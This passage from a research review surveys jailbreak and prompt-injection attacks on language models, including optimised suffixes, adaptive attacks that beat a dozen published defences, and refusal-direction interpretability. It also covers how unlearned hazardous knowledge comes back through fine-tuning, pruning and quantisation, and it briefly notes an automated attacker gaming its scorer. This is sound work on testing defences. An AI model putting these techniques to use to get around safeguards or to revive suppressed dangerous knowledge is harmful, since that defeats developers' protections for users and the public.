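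*Claudini* tests attacks on Meta-SecAlign-70B, a version of Llama 3.3 adversarially trained to resist prompt injection. Each attack had to make the model output the word "Hacked" instead of following the user's instruction. The best existing search, after automated tuning, succeeded on 82% of 50 new instructions, and an optimiser written by an AI agent succeeded on all of them. The agent had developed the optimiser on other models, using random target tokens. Adversarial training therefore did not stop these attacks from controlling the output, but forcing a model to output a chosen word is not evidence that it has suppressed knowledge.

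Circuit Breakers, the best-known example of representation rerouting, trains the model to move its activations away from their usual pattern when it starts to produce harmful text, much as the unlearning method RMU does for hazardous subjects. The aim is to make the harmful reply break down even if the attacker has forced an affirmative opening. This addresses a weakness of ordinary refusal training, because a suffix optimised only for the opening may no longer produce an answer.

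*AnchorRep* also changes a model's internal representations to block suffixes that transfer from other models. In the test with short GCG runs, the defended model resisted every suffix, including those from the ten-step search, which had worked 30% of the time on the undefended model. But blocking transferred suffixes may not stop a search run directly on the defended model.

### Misleading the search

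Snare, the method of Du and colleagues, tries to lead the search to suffixes that don't work. The developer chooses 100 rare "trap" tokens and fine-tunes the model so that adding one makes a suffix look promising. Let s be a random suffix and s′ the same suffix with one token replaced by a trap token. L is the token-forcing loss for an affirmative opening. Two of the training terms are

attraction = max(0, L(s′) − L(s) + γ)

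safety = max(0, η − L(s′))

The first term reaches zero when the trap token lowers the loss by at least γ. The second reaches zero when the loss with the trap token is still at least η. If η were 4.6, the affirmative opening would have a probability of at most 1%. The search therefore moves towards trap tokens, which lower the loss but leave it too high for the attack to work.

A third term makes the gradient favour trap tokens, which should put them on GCG's shortlists. A fourth term trains the model to respond to suffixes containing these tokens with harmless text that has no refusal phrases. An attacker who only checks for refusals will then stop the search too early. The automated attack AutoDAN uses this kind of check, and its rate of falsely declared successes rose to 96–100% on the three test models.

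Du and colleagues tried five suffix attacks on three models, with 100 requests for each combination. They report that Snare lowered the average success rate from 53% to 1%. The 1% figure excludes successful attacks whose prompts contained enough trap tokens to identify them. If those are included, 124 of 1,500 attacks (8.3%) succeeded. One attack designed for transfer still succeeded in 91 of 300 attempts. The trap tokens identified all 91, but this helps only if someone is checking the prompts.

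Further tests of Snare used attackers who knew about the defence. GCG failed on every request to Qwen-2.5-7B even when the attacker knew all the trap tokens, avoided them and ran the search for up to 4,000 steps. This suggests that Snare does more than mark the suffixes. But GCG had succeeded on only 28% of requests to this model before the defence was added, and these tests did not include the gradient-free search, which had succeeded on 94%.

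Ordinary refusal training on the same harmful requests was less effective. It cut AutoDAN's success rate from 29% to 14% on Llama-3-8B and from 49% to 20% on Vicuna-13B, but made no real difference on Qwen. Snare somewhat reduced general ability, at least on Vicuna, whose MMLU score fell from 54.6% to 50.4%.

Snare makes a failed search harder to interpret. Its training terms change how the loss responds to suffixes, but they do not require the model to lose the knowledge behind a harmful answer. GCG can therefore fail on a model that still contains that knowledge, and a developer who used GCG to check whether a behaviour was gone could wrongly conclude that it was.

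### Retesting defences with adaptive attacks

*The Attacker Moves Second* reports the broadest test of such defences. Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, retested 12 published defences. The original papers had mostly reported attack success rates near zero, based on tests with fixed lists of known attack prompts or standard searches that were not adapted to the defence.

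The new attacks were adaptive, meaning that the attacker redesigned them for each defence. All repeated a cycle of proposing prompts, scoring the results and using the best to propose more. In the reinforcement learning attack, a language model wrote the prompts, and training updated its weights to favour prompts that scored well. In the search attack, a language model rewrote the most promising earlier prompts, using comments and scores from a second model. Over 500 people also took part in an online competition with $20,000 in prizes.

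Six of the defences changed the prompt or the model's training:

| Defence | How it works | Adaptive attack | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks the trusted parts of the prompt | Search | Over 95% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after untrusted text | Search | Over 95% |
| RPO | Adds protective text found by optimisation | GCG | 96% |
| RPO | Adds protective text found by optimisation | Reinforcement learning | 98% |
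| Circuit Breakers | Reroutes internal representations | Reinforcement learning | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains on examples of prompt injection | Reinforcement learning | 100% |
| Meta-SecAlign | Trains on examples of prompt injection | Search | 96% |

Adaptive attacks succeeded far more often than the fixed attacks in the original tests, which had succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and prompt sandwiching, and 2% of the time against Meta-SecAlign. The other six defences relied on filters or similar checks around the model, and adaptive attacks got past them in most cases too.

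Of the defences in the table, only RPO and Circuit Breakers are meant to stop users from obtaining harmful content. The others protect against prompt injection. An agent that follows an instruction planted in a document, such as to send an email, has not revealed knowledge that training suppressed. The result for Circuit Breakers is therefore the most relevant here. The model still gave harmful responses once the attacker found the right prompts, so the rerouting had not made those responses impossible.

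The results give little evidence about whether optimised suffixes are better or worse than other attacks. Nasr and colleagues used GCG only against RPO, where its 96% success rate was about the same as the 98% for reinforcement learning. They nevertheless consider gradient-based attacks unreliable for language models and recommend methods that work with text directly. Their successful prompts were mostly readable, and some presented a harmful request as part of a story.

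The comparison between automated search and people covers 29 prompt injection scenarios. The search succeeded in 69% of them with up to 800 queries each, while at least one person succeeded in every scenario. This comparison favours people, because hundreds of them could try a scenario but the search had only one run. Three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the search did better than the other two. The search was therefore competitive with individuals, but a tester who relied on one automated run would have missed nearly a third of the weaknesses.

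Automated attackers can also exploit the scoring. In one experiment with StruQ, the attacker could choose both the target text and the surrounding prompt. It learned to repeat a string many times in the prompt, which made the model likely to copy it and earned a high score without usefully testing the defence. Nasr and colleagues checked the reported attacks by hand to make sure they did not rely on flaws in the scoring.

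### How models released in 2026 compare

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) tested three Anthropic models with automated jailbreaks. It used 7,826 harmful requests and counted an attack as successful only if at least four of five judge models agreed that the response was harmful. The attacker had no access to weights or probabilities.

Two attacks covered all three models. In the tree search, an attacker model wrote several versions of a request, dropped the weak ones and revised the rest after seeing the replies. In the persuasion attack, it reworded the request once, without feedback. The results, in per cent, were:

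| Measure | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search, success rate | 8.5 | 5.0 | 8.8 |
| Persuasion, success rate | 3.0 | 0.4 | 7.6 |
| Both attacks combined | 5.8 | 2.7 | 8.2 |
| Attempts that received any reply | 91.0 | 56.1 | 76.4 |
| Tree search, counting only attempts with a reply | 10.1 | 9.7 | 12.1 |
| Persuasion, counting only attempts with a reply | 3.1 | 0.7 | 9.5 |

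These rates are much lower than those for most laboratory attacks on open models, but they are still high enough to matter for a system with millions of users, especially since most successful tree searches needed only one or two rounds of revision. Fixed disguises, such as encoding the request, succeeded at most 0.2% of the time on Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, the two models on which Franco tried them.

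The newer Fable 5.1 did worse overall than Fable 5. Part of the difference may come from the newer attacker model Franco used for Fable 5.1. He considers the direction of the change more reliable than its size. The rates also depend on how strict the judges are. When all five had to agree, the combined rates fell to 1.4% for Opus 4.8, 0.8% for Fable 5 and 4.1% for Fable 5.1. No one has checked a large sample of the responses by hand.

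The security vendor 0DIN tested the jailbreaks in its own catalogue and found that 130 still worked on Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5, although the Fable 5 figure comes from a shortened test. A decline in working known jailbreaks would be expected if developers train against published attacks, and it is compatible with Franco's finding that new, adaptive attacks still work.

Franco did not test suffixes optimised with gradients, so his results don't show how these models would respond to them. Such suffixes transfer poorly from Qwen to other model families, which suggests that they are currently a smaller threat to closed models than adaptive attacks in ordinary language. They are a greater threat to open models, because the attacker can optimise them on the model itself.

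### Separating the model from the system

A commercial chatbot may include filters, hidden instructions and monitoring as well as a model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes the two as configurations of a single model. Fable 5.1, the version for general use, has extra safeguards that block certain tasks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. A request could therefore fail on Fable 5.1 and succeed on Mythos 5.1 even though their weights are the same.

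In Franco's two main attacks, 9.2% of cybersecurity requests succeeded on Opus 4.8, compared with 0.3% on Fable 5 and 1.2% on Fable 5.1. Fable 5 may have learned to refuse these requests more reliably. But Anthropic also released it with separate classifiers that detect and block dangerous uses in cybersecurity, and these may account for some or all of the difference. The empty responses could likewise have come from the model or from something that stopped its answer.

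A reported jailbreak can be hard to interpret. Soon after Fable 5's launch, an independent hacker claimed to have jailbroken it with a prompt. Anthropic denied that it was a real jailbreak, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*. The company has since published a draft scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks, which could make such claims easier to compare.

Deployed systems also change without notice. Meade and colleagues drew few conclusions from their GPT results partly because OpenAI could have blocked the published suffixes. A suffix that worked in 2023 might fail now because of better training, a new filter or a different system message. To find out whether the behaviour itself is gone, a tester needs to run the attack on a fixed copy of the model without the surrounding safeguards, which for closed models usually requires the developer's cooperation.

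## What a suffix does inside the model

Researchers who have a model's weights can run the model on the same request with and without a suffix and compare the activations. If the suffix only interferes with refusal, the answer most likely comes from knowledge already in the weights. Much of this work starts from a single activation pattern that appears to control refusal.

### The refusal direction

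Arditi and colleagues found the pattern by comparing averages. They ran 13 open chat models, with 1.8 to 72 billion weights, on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. For each layer, and for each template token after the instruction, they computed

r = average activation on harmful instructions − average activation on harmless instructions

Each r is a list of numbers that defines a direction in the space of possible activations. They chose the candidate that best controlled refusal on a separate set of instructions while changing little else. To remove this refusal direction, they changed every activation x to

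x′ = x − (r̂ · x) r̂

where r̂ is r scaled to length 1. If x is (3, 4) and r̂ is (1, 0), the result is (0, 4), so the part of x along r̂ disappears and the rest stays the same.

With the direction removed, the models refused far fewer harmful requests. Adding r made them refuse even harmless ones. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. In the largest model of each of the five families, a weight edit equivalent to removing the direction changed the MMLU score by at most 1.4 percentage points. Scores on TruthfulQA, a test about common misconceptions, fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points, possibly because its questions about conspiracies and misinformation are close to topics that models refuse.

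This is good evidence that refusal training blocks knowledge rather than removing it. Computing r requires harmful instructions but no harmful answers, and r also works on requests not used to compute it, so r probably does not supply the answers.

### One suffix on a small model

Arditi and colleagues then tested whether a suffix affects the same direction. They took one suffix that worked on Qwen 1.8B Chat and ran the model on 128 harmful instructions with no suffix, with that suffix, and with a random suffix of the same length. They measured the cosine similarity between r and the activation at the last token before the reply. A value of 1 means the two point in the same direction, and 0 means they are unrelated.

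The similarity was high for the unchanged instructions and stayed high with random suffixes. The adversarial suffix lowered it to about the level of 128 harmless instructions. The random suffixes show that adding just any text would not have had the same effect.

The change seems to come from attention heads, the components that copy information from earlier tokens and give some tokens more weight than others. Arditi and colleagues examined the eight heads that contributed most to the refusal direction. These heads normally attend to the instruction, but with the adversarial suffix they attended mostly to the suffix, and their contribution to the refusal direction dropped sharply.

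The test covered only one suffix and one small model, but more recent evidence from a larger model supports its result. *TERM* (2026) describes a defence that adjusts activations in Llama-3.1-8B without using the refusal direction. A later check found that the defence had still moved GCG prompts towards that direction and harmless prompts away from it.

### Safety training and the first few tokens

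*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) offers an explanation for why GCG's affirmative target works. Qi and colleagues compared the chat and base versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, token by token, on the text of harmful answers. The two versions' predictions differed much more at the first few tokens than at later ones. They call this shallow safety alignment.

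The probability of a harmful answer h to a request x is

P(h | x) = P(h₁ | x) × P(h₂, h₃, … | x, h₁)

The probability of a suppressed answer is the probability of its opening token multiplied by the probability of the rest given that opening. Safety training can make this product tiny by lowering only the first factor. If an attacker then forces the opening, the rest of the answer is still almost as likely as it was before safety training. A suffix search with an affirmative target therefore attacks the part of the answer that training changed most.

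Two experiments support this. In one, Qi and colleagues started the base models' replies with a refusal. The base version of Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers to 68.6% of 330 harmful requests, but to only 2.1% when its reply began "I apologize, but I cannot". In the other, they started the chat version's replies with the first tokens of a harmful answer. The success rate was 42.1% with five tokens and 57.0% with 40. These openings came from a jailbroken GPT-3.5, so the longer ones supplied a little of the answer, but five tokens produced most of the effect.

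Qi and colleagues also trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 256 examples in which a refusal could follow up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer. After this training, starting the model's reply with harmful text led it to continue harmfully at most 4.5% of the time, and GCG's success rate on AdvBench fell from 65.6% to 19.0%. Much of GCG's success, but not all, therefore depends on the first few tokens of the reply.

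*ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes the safety training of current models as shallow, but cites Qi and colleagues' work on older models as evidence. It also presents an alternative design in which the model assesses the request and reaches a decision before answering. In that design, safety training affects the whole assessment.

### How the suffix takes over attention

Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025), in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, found that many suffixes still help when the attacker has already written an affirmative opening into the reply, so these suffixes must do more than force that opening.

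One study used GCG to produce 1,200 suffixes for Gemma2-2B, each tuned to a single request, and combined them with 741 harmful instructions to make almost 900,000 prompts. A classifier graded each response from 0 to 1, and a grade of at least 0.65 counted as a success. Most suffixes worked on more than 2% of the instructions, and the strongest worked on 20% to 60%, which is well over a hundred instructions each.

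To find out which connections the attack needs, Ben-Tov and colleagues used attention knockout on 1,000 successful attacks. This method prevents chosen tokens from attending to other chosen tokens in every layer. Almost every attack failed when the template tokens just before the reply could not attend to the suffix, even if the reply was forced to begin with "Sure". Blocking the suffix's connections to later tokens only occasionally made an attack fail. Even when the reply began with a full affirmative opening, cutting the suffix's connection to the template tokens stopped more than 60% of the successful attacks for most suffixes.

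Knockout shows that the connection is necessary. A second experiment tested whether it is enough, using 300 pairs of prompts with the same instruction, one that had failed and one that had succeeded. Most of the failed attacks worked when they were rerun with the attention outputs at their template tokens replaced by those from the successful prompt, a technique called patching. Patching the first few tokens of the reply as well brought a small further improvement.

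The patched prompt did not include the successful suffix, so the model could not have copied an answer from it while writing. The patched activations could have contained an answer, since Fort found that a single activation can determine over 100 tokens. But those activations came from the same model reading the same request, and the only new input was a short suffix with room for a few hundred bits. They much more plausibly carried a signal to comply.

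Ben-Tov and colleagues measured the suffix's influence with a dominance score. At each layer, the attention output at the last template token, y, is a sum of contributions from the tokens it can attend to. If the suffix contributes y_s, its score is

D_s = (y_s · y) / (y · y)

The scores of all the tokens add up to 1. Suppose the suffix contributes (3, 1) and the instruction contributes (1, −1), for a total of (4, 0). The suffix then has a score of 12/16, or 0.75, and the instruction has 0.25.

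Averaged over the upper half of the layers, GCG suffixes had about 1.5 times the dominance of the other text tested, which included random text, irrelevant facts, formatting instructions, and handwritten jailbreaks that demanded a particular opening. In one example, the instruction's influence began to fade after layer 7 and the suffix dominated after layer 15. The model can still answer the specific request because the tokens of its reply can attend to the instruction directly.

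### Why some suffixes work more widely

Suffixes with greater dominance tended to work on more requests. Across 350 suffixes, Ben-Tov and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.55 between universality and average dominance at layer 20 (95% confidence interval 0.47 to 0.62). This leaves about 70% of the variation in the ranks unexplained. The relationship also held when they looked only at prompts the model had refused, so it does not simply reflect a difference between successful and failed attempts.

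Interventions give better evidence that dominance is a cause. Ben-Tov and colleagues added a term to GCG's loss that rewards attention from the template tokens to the suffix. In a separate experiment, they left the suffixes alone and weakened the 1% of connections from the user's text to the template tokens that had the highest attention scores. The first two columns of results below show how many instructions an average suffix worked on, and the last two show the success rate on a fixed set of about 1,500 attack prompts:

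| Model | Ordinary GCG | GCG with the attention term | Normal model | Model with weakened connections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | 11.2% | 20.9% | 60.0% | 9.3% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 35.1% | 38.6% | 60.0% | 16.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.1% | 9.5% | 60.0% | 23.7% |

The attention term made a clear difference on Gemma and Llama, but the gain on Qwen was about the size of the margin of error. Weakening the connections lowered MMLU scores by 1 point or less, so it did not work by breaking the model. However, the attack prompts were not optimised against the modified models, so an adaptive attacker might do better.

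*Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* examines the same question using the refusal direction. The study generated 10,000 suffixes on each of four models, 100 for each of 100 requests, and tested whether they transferred to the other requests. For a request with activation a, which becomes a_s when the suffix is added, it defines

push = a · r − a_s · r

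A larger push means that the suffix moves the activation further away from refusal. The study also measured how strongly the request alone activated the refusal direction, and how far the suffix moved the activation at right angles to that direction. A logistic regression then estimated how each factor affected success, with about 990,000 pairs of requests and suffixes per model:

| Factor | Qwen-2.5-3B | Vicuna-13B | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3.2-1B |
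|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push away from refusal | 3.05 | 3.45 | 3.61 | 1.06 |
| Refusal signal of the request alone | −1.29 | −4.85 | −1.38 | −0.18 |
| Movement at right angles | 0.29 | −0.78 | −0.28 | 0.53 |

A coefficient of 1.06 means that a push one standard deviation larger multiplies the odds of success by about 2.9 when the other factors are at their averages. For Llama-2-7B the multiplier is about 37. Push was the strongest factor in every model except Vicuna, where the request's own refusal signal mattered more. That signal had no statistically significant effect in Llama 3.2. Movement at right angles had a smaller effect, which was positive in two models and negative in the other two. Similarity in meaning between two requests only weakly predicted whether a suffix would transfer from one to the other.

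Part of the link between push and success holds almost by definition, because the refusal direction is the direction that controls refusal. A more demanding test is to reward push during the search and see whether the suffixes improve. On Llama 3.2, the best of six settings raised the success rate from 1.4% to 2.1%, but the two strongest settings lowered it to about 1%. Push also helped predict which suffixes would transfer from Llama 3.2 to Qwen. Too few suffixes transferred from Qwen to Llama 3.2 for the study to find a significant effect.

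### Features that suffixes share

Saiyed, Sadiekh and Agarwal (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for similarities between suffixes without choosing a direction in advance. A sparse autoencoder is a separately trained network that breaks an activation down into a few active features from a long list, many of which correspond to recognisable concepts. For each suffix they listed the most active features, then compared pairs of lists with the Jaccard index:

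J(A, B) = features in both lists / features in at least one list

The average overlap was 0.36 between suffixes from different source models and 0.09 between suffixes and random text. If each list had 100 features, two such suffixes would share about 53, while a suffix and a random text would share about 17. Saiyed and colleagues conclude that searches converge on a common set of features, which would explain why suffixes transfer.

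Part of the overlap may arise because GCG suffixes are all unusual strings of tokens, regardless of their effect on refusal. The overlap also doesn't make transfer reliable, since GCG suffixes in the same experiments transferred between ordinary models with a median success rate of only 8.75%.

Saiyed and colleagues also inserted the autoencoder into the model, so that later layers received its reconstruction of the activation. Across six models with 2 to 70 billion weights, GCG's median success rate fell from 55.0% to 19.05%, even though the search ran on the modified model. This suggests that attacks depend on details the reconstruction loses. At one late layer of Llama-3.1-8B, however, inserting the autoencoder raised the success rate of harmful requests with no suffix to 23.9%.

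### More than one direction

Several results show that a single direction does not fully describe refusal. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) used optimisation to search for regions of activation space that control refusal. In every model it tested, from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, it found cones with up to five dimensions in which every direction controlled refusal.

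Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of dangerous requests, incomplete questions and tasks the model cannot perform. The cosine similarity between two directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were almost perpendicular. But adding any of them made the model refuse more requests of every kind, including harmless ones. The choice of direction mainly affected the style of the refusal. Removing the safety direction almost eliminated safety refusals, but the model still refused roughly 30% to 50% of the time for several other kinds. A suffix that suppresses one direction may therefore leave other reasons for refusing in place.

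A model's representation of harm also seems to be separate from its tendency to refuse. In *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues found a harmfulness direction at the last token of the instruction and the refusal direction at the template tokens that follow. In Llama 2, the cosine similarity between the two directions was only about 0.1. Removing the template tokens could stop the model from refusing, which fits Ben-Tov and colleagues' finding that suffixes act on those tokens.

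Zhao and colleagues tested the difference between the harmfulness and refusal directions by asking the model whether a request could cause harm, with "Certainly" and "No" as the possible answers. For a harmless request, such as making a cake, adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction left it at "No". The two directions clearly have different effects, but it is less clear that the refusal direction leaves the model's assessment of harm unchanged, because adding that direction would also make the word "No" more likely.

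A model's representation of harm appears to feed into its representation of refusal. In *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025) used sparse autoencoders on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B and found that turning down harm-related features also suppressed refusal-related features, much more than turning down random features did. An attack could therefore prevent refusal by hiding the harm from the model or by breaking the link between the two representations.

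Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, found that jailbreaks can suppress either the refusal signal or the harmfulness signal in Llama-3.1-8B. A jailbreak that assigned the model a persona suppressed only the refusal signal. One that reworded the request suppressed the harmfulness signal, and one that disguised it as code suppressed both. Once the model had begun to write its answer, the harmfulness signal was strong under the first two jailbreaks and had partly returned under the third. Chua and colleagues did not test GCG. Arditi and colleagues' suffix experiment doesn't settle which signal GCG suppresses, because their refusal direction could, as they acknowledge, also represent harm or danger.

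### Knowledge behind the gate

In most of these experiments, refusal behaves like a gate between the request and the answer. A suffix changes a few activations just before the reply, and the model then writes text it could already produce. This would explain why one short string works on many unrelated requests, and why removing the refusal direction has a similar effect without any suffix.

The main evidence that refusal leaves a model's knowledge intact is that models still scored well on MMLU after researchers removed the refusal direction. The suffix experiments did not measure whether the answers were correct, so they do not rule out a loss of accuracy like the one Nikolić and colleagues measured.

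The detailed studies of suffixes also used small models, mostly with 1 to 13 billion weights, and none of these models write out their reasoning before answering. In a reasoning model, the tokens just before the final answer include the model's own reasoning, so a suffix that controls only the template tokens may have less influence on the answer.

Unlearning may not create this kind of gate. RMU disrupts activations instead of teaching refusal, so an affirmative opening helps little on a multiple-choice test like WMDP. An input-level attack would have to prevent the disruption or keep the model from treating the text as hazardous. Łucki and colleagues have tried removing a comparable direction from unlearned models.

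## Recovering unlearned knowledge by changing the weights

Someone who has an unlearned model's weights can recover the knowledge without searching for a string, by training the model further, deleting some of its weights or storing the weights with fewer bits. These attacks are often quick, largely because of how unlearning changes the weights.

### The main unlearning losses

Ordinary training on a text x lowers −log P(x). Gradient ascent reverses the sign for the forget set:

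L_GA = average of log P(x) over the forget set

This loss has no lower limit, because log P(x) keeps falling as P(x) approaches zero, and nothing in it protects the model's other abilities. Gradient difference adds ordinary training on the retain set:

L_GD = average of log P(x) over the forget set − average of log P(x) over the retain set

*LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* describes gradient ascent as a new training path that leaves the underlying representations largely intact. The method does not reverse the steps by which the model learned.

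Negative preference optimisation (NPO) compares P(x) with P_ref(x), the probability that a frozen copy of the original model gives to the same text:

L_NPO = average of (2/β) · log(1 + (P(x) / P_ref(x))^β) over the forget set

where β is a positive constant. If r is the ratio of the two probabilities, the gradient is that of gradient ascent multiplied by 2r^β / (1 + r^β). This factor is 1 at the start, when r = 1. With β = 0.1, it falls to 0.18 once the text has become ten billion times less likely. NPO therefore eases off as it succeeds, which makes it less likely to ruin the model.

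RMU's forget and retain terms are squared distances between activations, where h is a token's activation at a chosen layer:

L_RMU = average of ‖h − c·u‖² over the forget set + α · average of ‖h − h_ref‖² over the retain set

Here u is the random direction, c sets how far to push, and h_ref is the original model's activation. Implementations usually change the weights of only a few layers, so the later layers stay as they were.

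### What each attack needs

A customer of a fine-tuning service can use only the first three attacks below. Pruning (deleting weights, usually by setting them to zero) and quantisation (storing weights with fewer bits) require direct access to the weights.

| Attack | What else the attacker needs | Why it could work |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on forget data | Some of the removed texts | It reverses the unlearning objective, though it may also teach the answers |
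| Fine-tuning on related text | Public material on the subject | It adjusts many of the weights that unlearning changed |
| Fine-tuning on unrelated text | Any ordinary text | It may restore normal processing in general |
| Pruning | Sample texts, to locate the weights to delete | It removes weights that carry out the suppression |
| Quantisation | Nothing | Rounding can cancel small changes to the weights |

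### Relearning from harmless text

Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, tried to recover unlearned knowledge by training the model on text that did not contain it. They taught Phi-1.5, a small open model, about the fictitious authors in TOFU, then used gradient ascent to remove ten of them. Next, they trained the model on text that named one book by each of the ten and tested whether it could give the titles of their other books. After light unlearning, the attack succeeded more than 70% of the time. Longer unlearning made the titles harder to recover.

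As a control, they fine-tuned a fresh copy of Phi-1.5, which had no earlier training on the ten authors, on the same relearning text. It never produced any of the missing titles, while the model that had learned and unlearned them did so 20% to 40% of the time, depending on how long the relearning lasted. The test covered only ten authors, but nobody could guess an invented title, so the difference is good evidence that the titles came from information left in the weights.

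More relearning did not always recover more knowledge. In one case the model produced the right title after 30 steps, but after 48 steps it produced a variation on the title in the relearning text. A tester who trains for too long could therefore miss knowledge that a shorter run would have recovered.

Hu and colleagues also tested hazardous knowledge. They had GPT-4 write background paragraphs related to 15 WMDP questions, based on public articles, and filtered out any that contained the answers. GPT-4 then scored the model's free-form answers to 70 questions on a scale of 1 to 10. The original Zephyr-7B averaged 5.92. Unlearning with gradient ascent, gradient difference or NPO lowered the average to between 1.0 and 1.7, and relearning on the background paragraphs raised it to between 5.1 and 5.2. In this version of the experiment, unlearning trained only a small set of added weights, which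 Hu and colleagues think makes recovery easier.

This evidence is weaker than the TOFU result. The judge rated how well a response addressed the question, so a wrong but relevant answer could score well. The experiment also lacked an equivalent control, because Zephyr had already learned biology and no version without that knowledge was available.

One experiment compared how well different texts restored unlearned knowledge. After unlearning by gradient ascent, the model scored 24.7% on multiple-choice WMDP questions. Training on related English paragraphs raised the score to 47.8%, and training on related German paragraphs raised it to 43.8%, so the relearning text did not need to share the wording of the questions. Training on gibberish left the score at 25.1%, which means that further training alone was not enough.

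For RMU, the result depended on the type of question:

| Zephyr-7B | Multiple-choice accuracy | Judge's score for written answers |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 51.8% | 5.92 |
| After RMU | 30.9% | 1.89 |
| After relearning | 48.1% | 2.24 |
| After resetting the altered layer to zero, then relearning | 40.3% | 4.84 |

Ordinary relearning restored 83% of the lost multiple-choice score but only 9% of the lost score for written answers, many of which just repeated a single token. Resetting the layer that RMU had corrupted raised recovery on written answers to 73%, though the attacker has to know which layer to reset. A tester who looked only at written answers after ordinary relearning would have concluded that the knowledge was gone.

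### Why related text helps

Most unlearning losses lower the probability of each token given the tokens before it. Hu and colleagues argue that this leaves the associations between parts of a text in place, so relearning one part can restore another. To test this, they made Llama-2-7B memorise lists of names that repeated "Anthony Mark", and then unlearn them. They then retrained the model on text that stopped at "Anthony". The probability of "Mark" rose too, although that text never contained it.

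Stronger associations were recovered more often. The longest relearning run recovered the pair in every test when it had appeared seven times, in 23% of tests when it had appeared three times, and in none when it had appeared once.

A text's topic may not be the only thing that determines how well training on it recovers unlearned knowledge. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) repeats earlier comparisons that had given different texts different numbers of training steps, this time using equal budgets and recording the highest recovery at any step. It argues that sentence structure similar to that of the forget set is an overlooked cause of relearning. If so, a harmless text could revive knowledge because of its sentence structure, and a developer could not judge the risk of a fine-tuning dataset from its subject alone.

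### Five samples from another subject

Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond forgetting*, found that fine-tuning on one hazardous subject can restore another. They studied a relative of RMU that trains the model to add a fixed vector to its original activations on forget-set text. The vector can be random, or it can represent a concept such as truthfulness or refusal. They removed biology and cybersecurity knowledge from Zephyr-7B together, then attacked the result. The WMDP biology scores, in per cent, were as follows, compared with 63.9 for the original model:

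| Vector used in unlearning | Before attack | Five cybersecurity samples | Five biology samples | Pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 26.8 | 58.1 | 59.0 | 57.2 |
| Truthfulness | 29.7 | 34.3 | 25.3 | 56.1 |
| Sentiment | 26.5 | 27.6 | 29.1 | 49.9 |
| Refusal | 26.2 | 28.1 | 44.8 | 47.6 |

With the random vector, fine-tuning on five cybersecurity samples restored 84% of the lost biology score, and fine-tuning on five biology samples restored 46% of the lost cybersecurity score. Fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia text did not bring the knowledge back. Five samples about computer security could hardly have taught the model the answers to over a thousand biology questions. More likely, unlearning the two subjects together created a disruption that affected both, and fine-tuning on either one weakened it.

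For the pruning attack, Dang and colleagues estimated how much each weight mattered for forgetting and for ordinary text. They then deleted weights that ranked high for forgetting but not for ordinary text. They tried several thresholds and reported the one with the best WMDP score, which slightly overstates the attack's success. Even so, deleting weights gives a model very little new information about biology, so most of the recovered knowledge must already have been in the model.

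Three of the four models seemed fairly resistant when the attacker fine-tuned them on only five cybersecurity samples. Pruning raised all four to at least 47.6%, so this resistance did not show that the knowledge was gone.

### Recovery by rounding

Quantisation is a routine way to fit a model into less memory. A user who quantises an unlearned model to run it on a cheaper computer may undo the unlearning by accident. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, describe the rounding as

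Q(w) = Δ · round(w / Δ), with Δ = (largest absolute weight in the group) / 2^(N−1)

where N is the number of bits. If the largest weight is 200, the steps between stored values are 25 with 4 bits and about 1.56 with 8 bits. Suppose unlearning moves a weight from 30 to 33. With 4 bits, both values become 25 and the change disappears. With 8 bits they become 29.7 and 32.8, so most of the change survives.

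Zhang and colleagues tested this on MUSE, a benchmark whose forget sets include the Harry Potter novels. They gave each model the start of a passage and scored how closely its continuation matched the original text, from 0 to 100:

| Model | Full precision | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 99.8 | 99.0 | 85.3 |
| Fine-tuned without the novels | 14.3 | – | 13.6 |
| Gradient ascent, with a penalty for changed predictions on the retain set | 13.0 | 12.4 | 75.6 |
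| NPO, with the same penalty | 12.4 | 11.7 | 70.9 |
| NPO, with training on the retain set | 0.4 | 0.9 | 66.0 |
| Gradient difference | 0.0 | 0.8 | 17.9 |
| Gradient ascent alone | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The second row is the control, a model that had never trained on the novels. Rounding did not help this model, so rounding does not create the knowledge. Gradient ascent alone looks perfectly secure only because it destroyed the model, which also scored zero on questions about the retain set.

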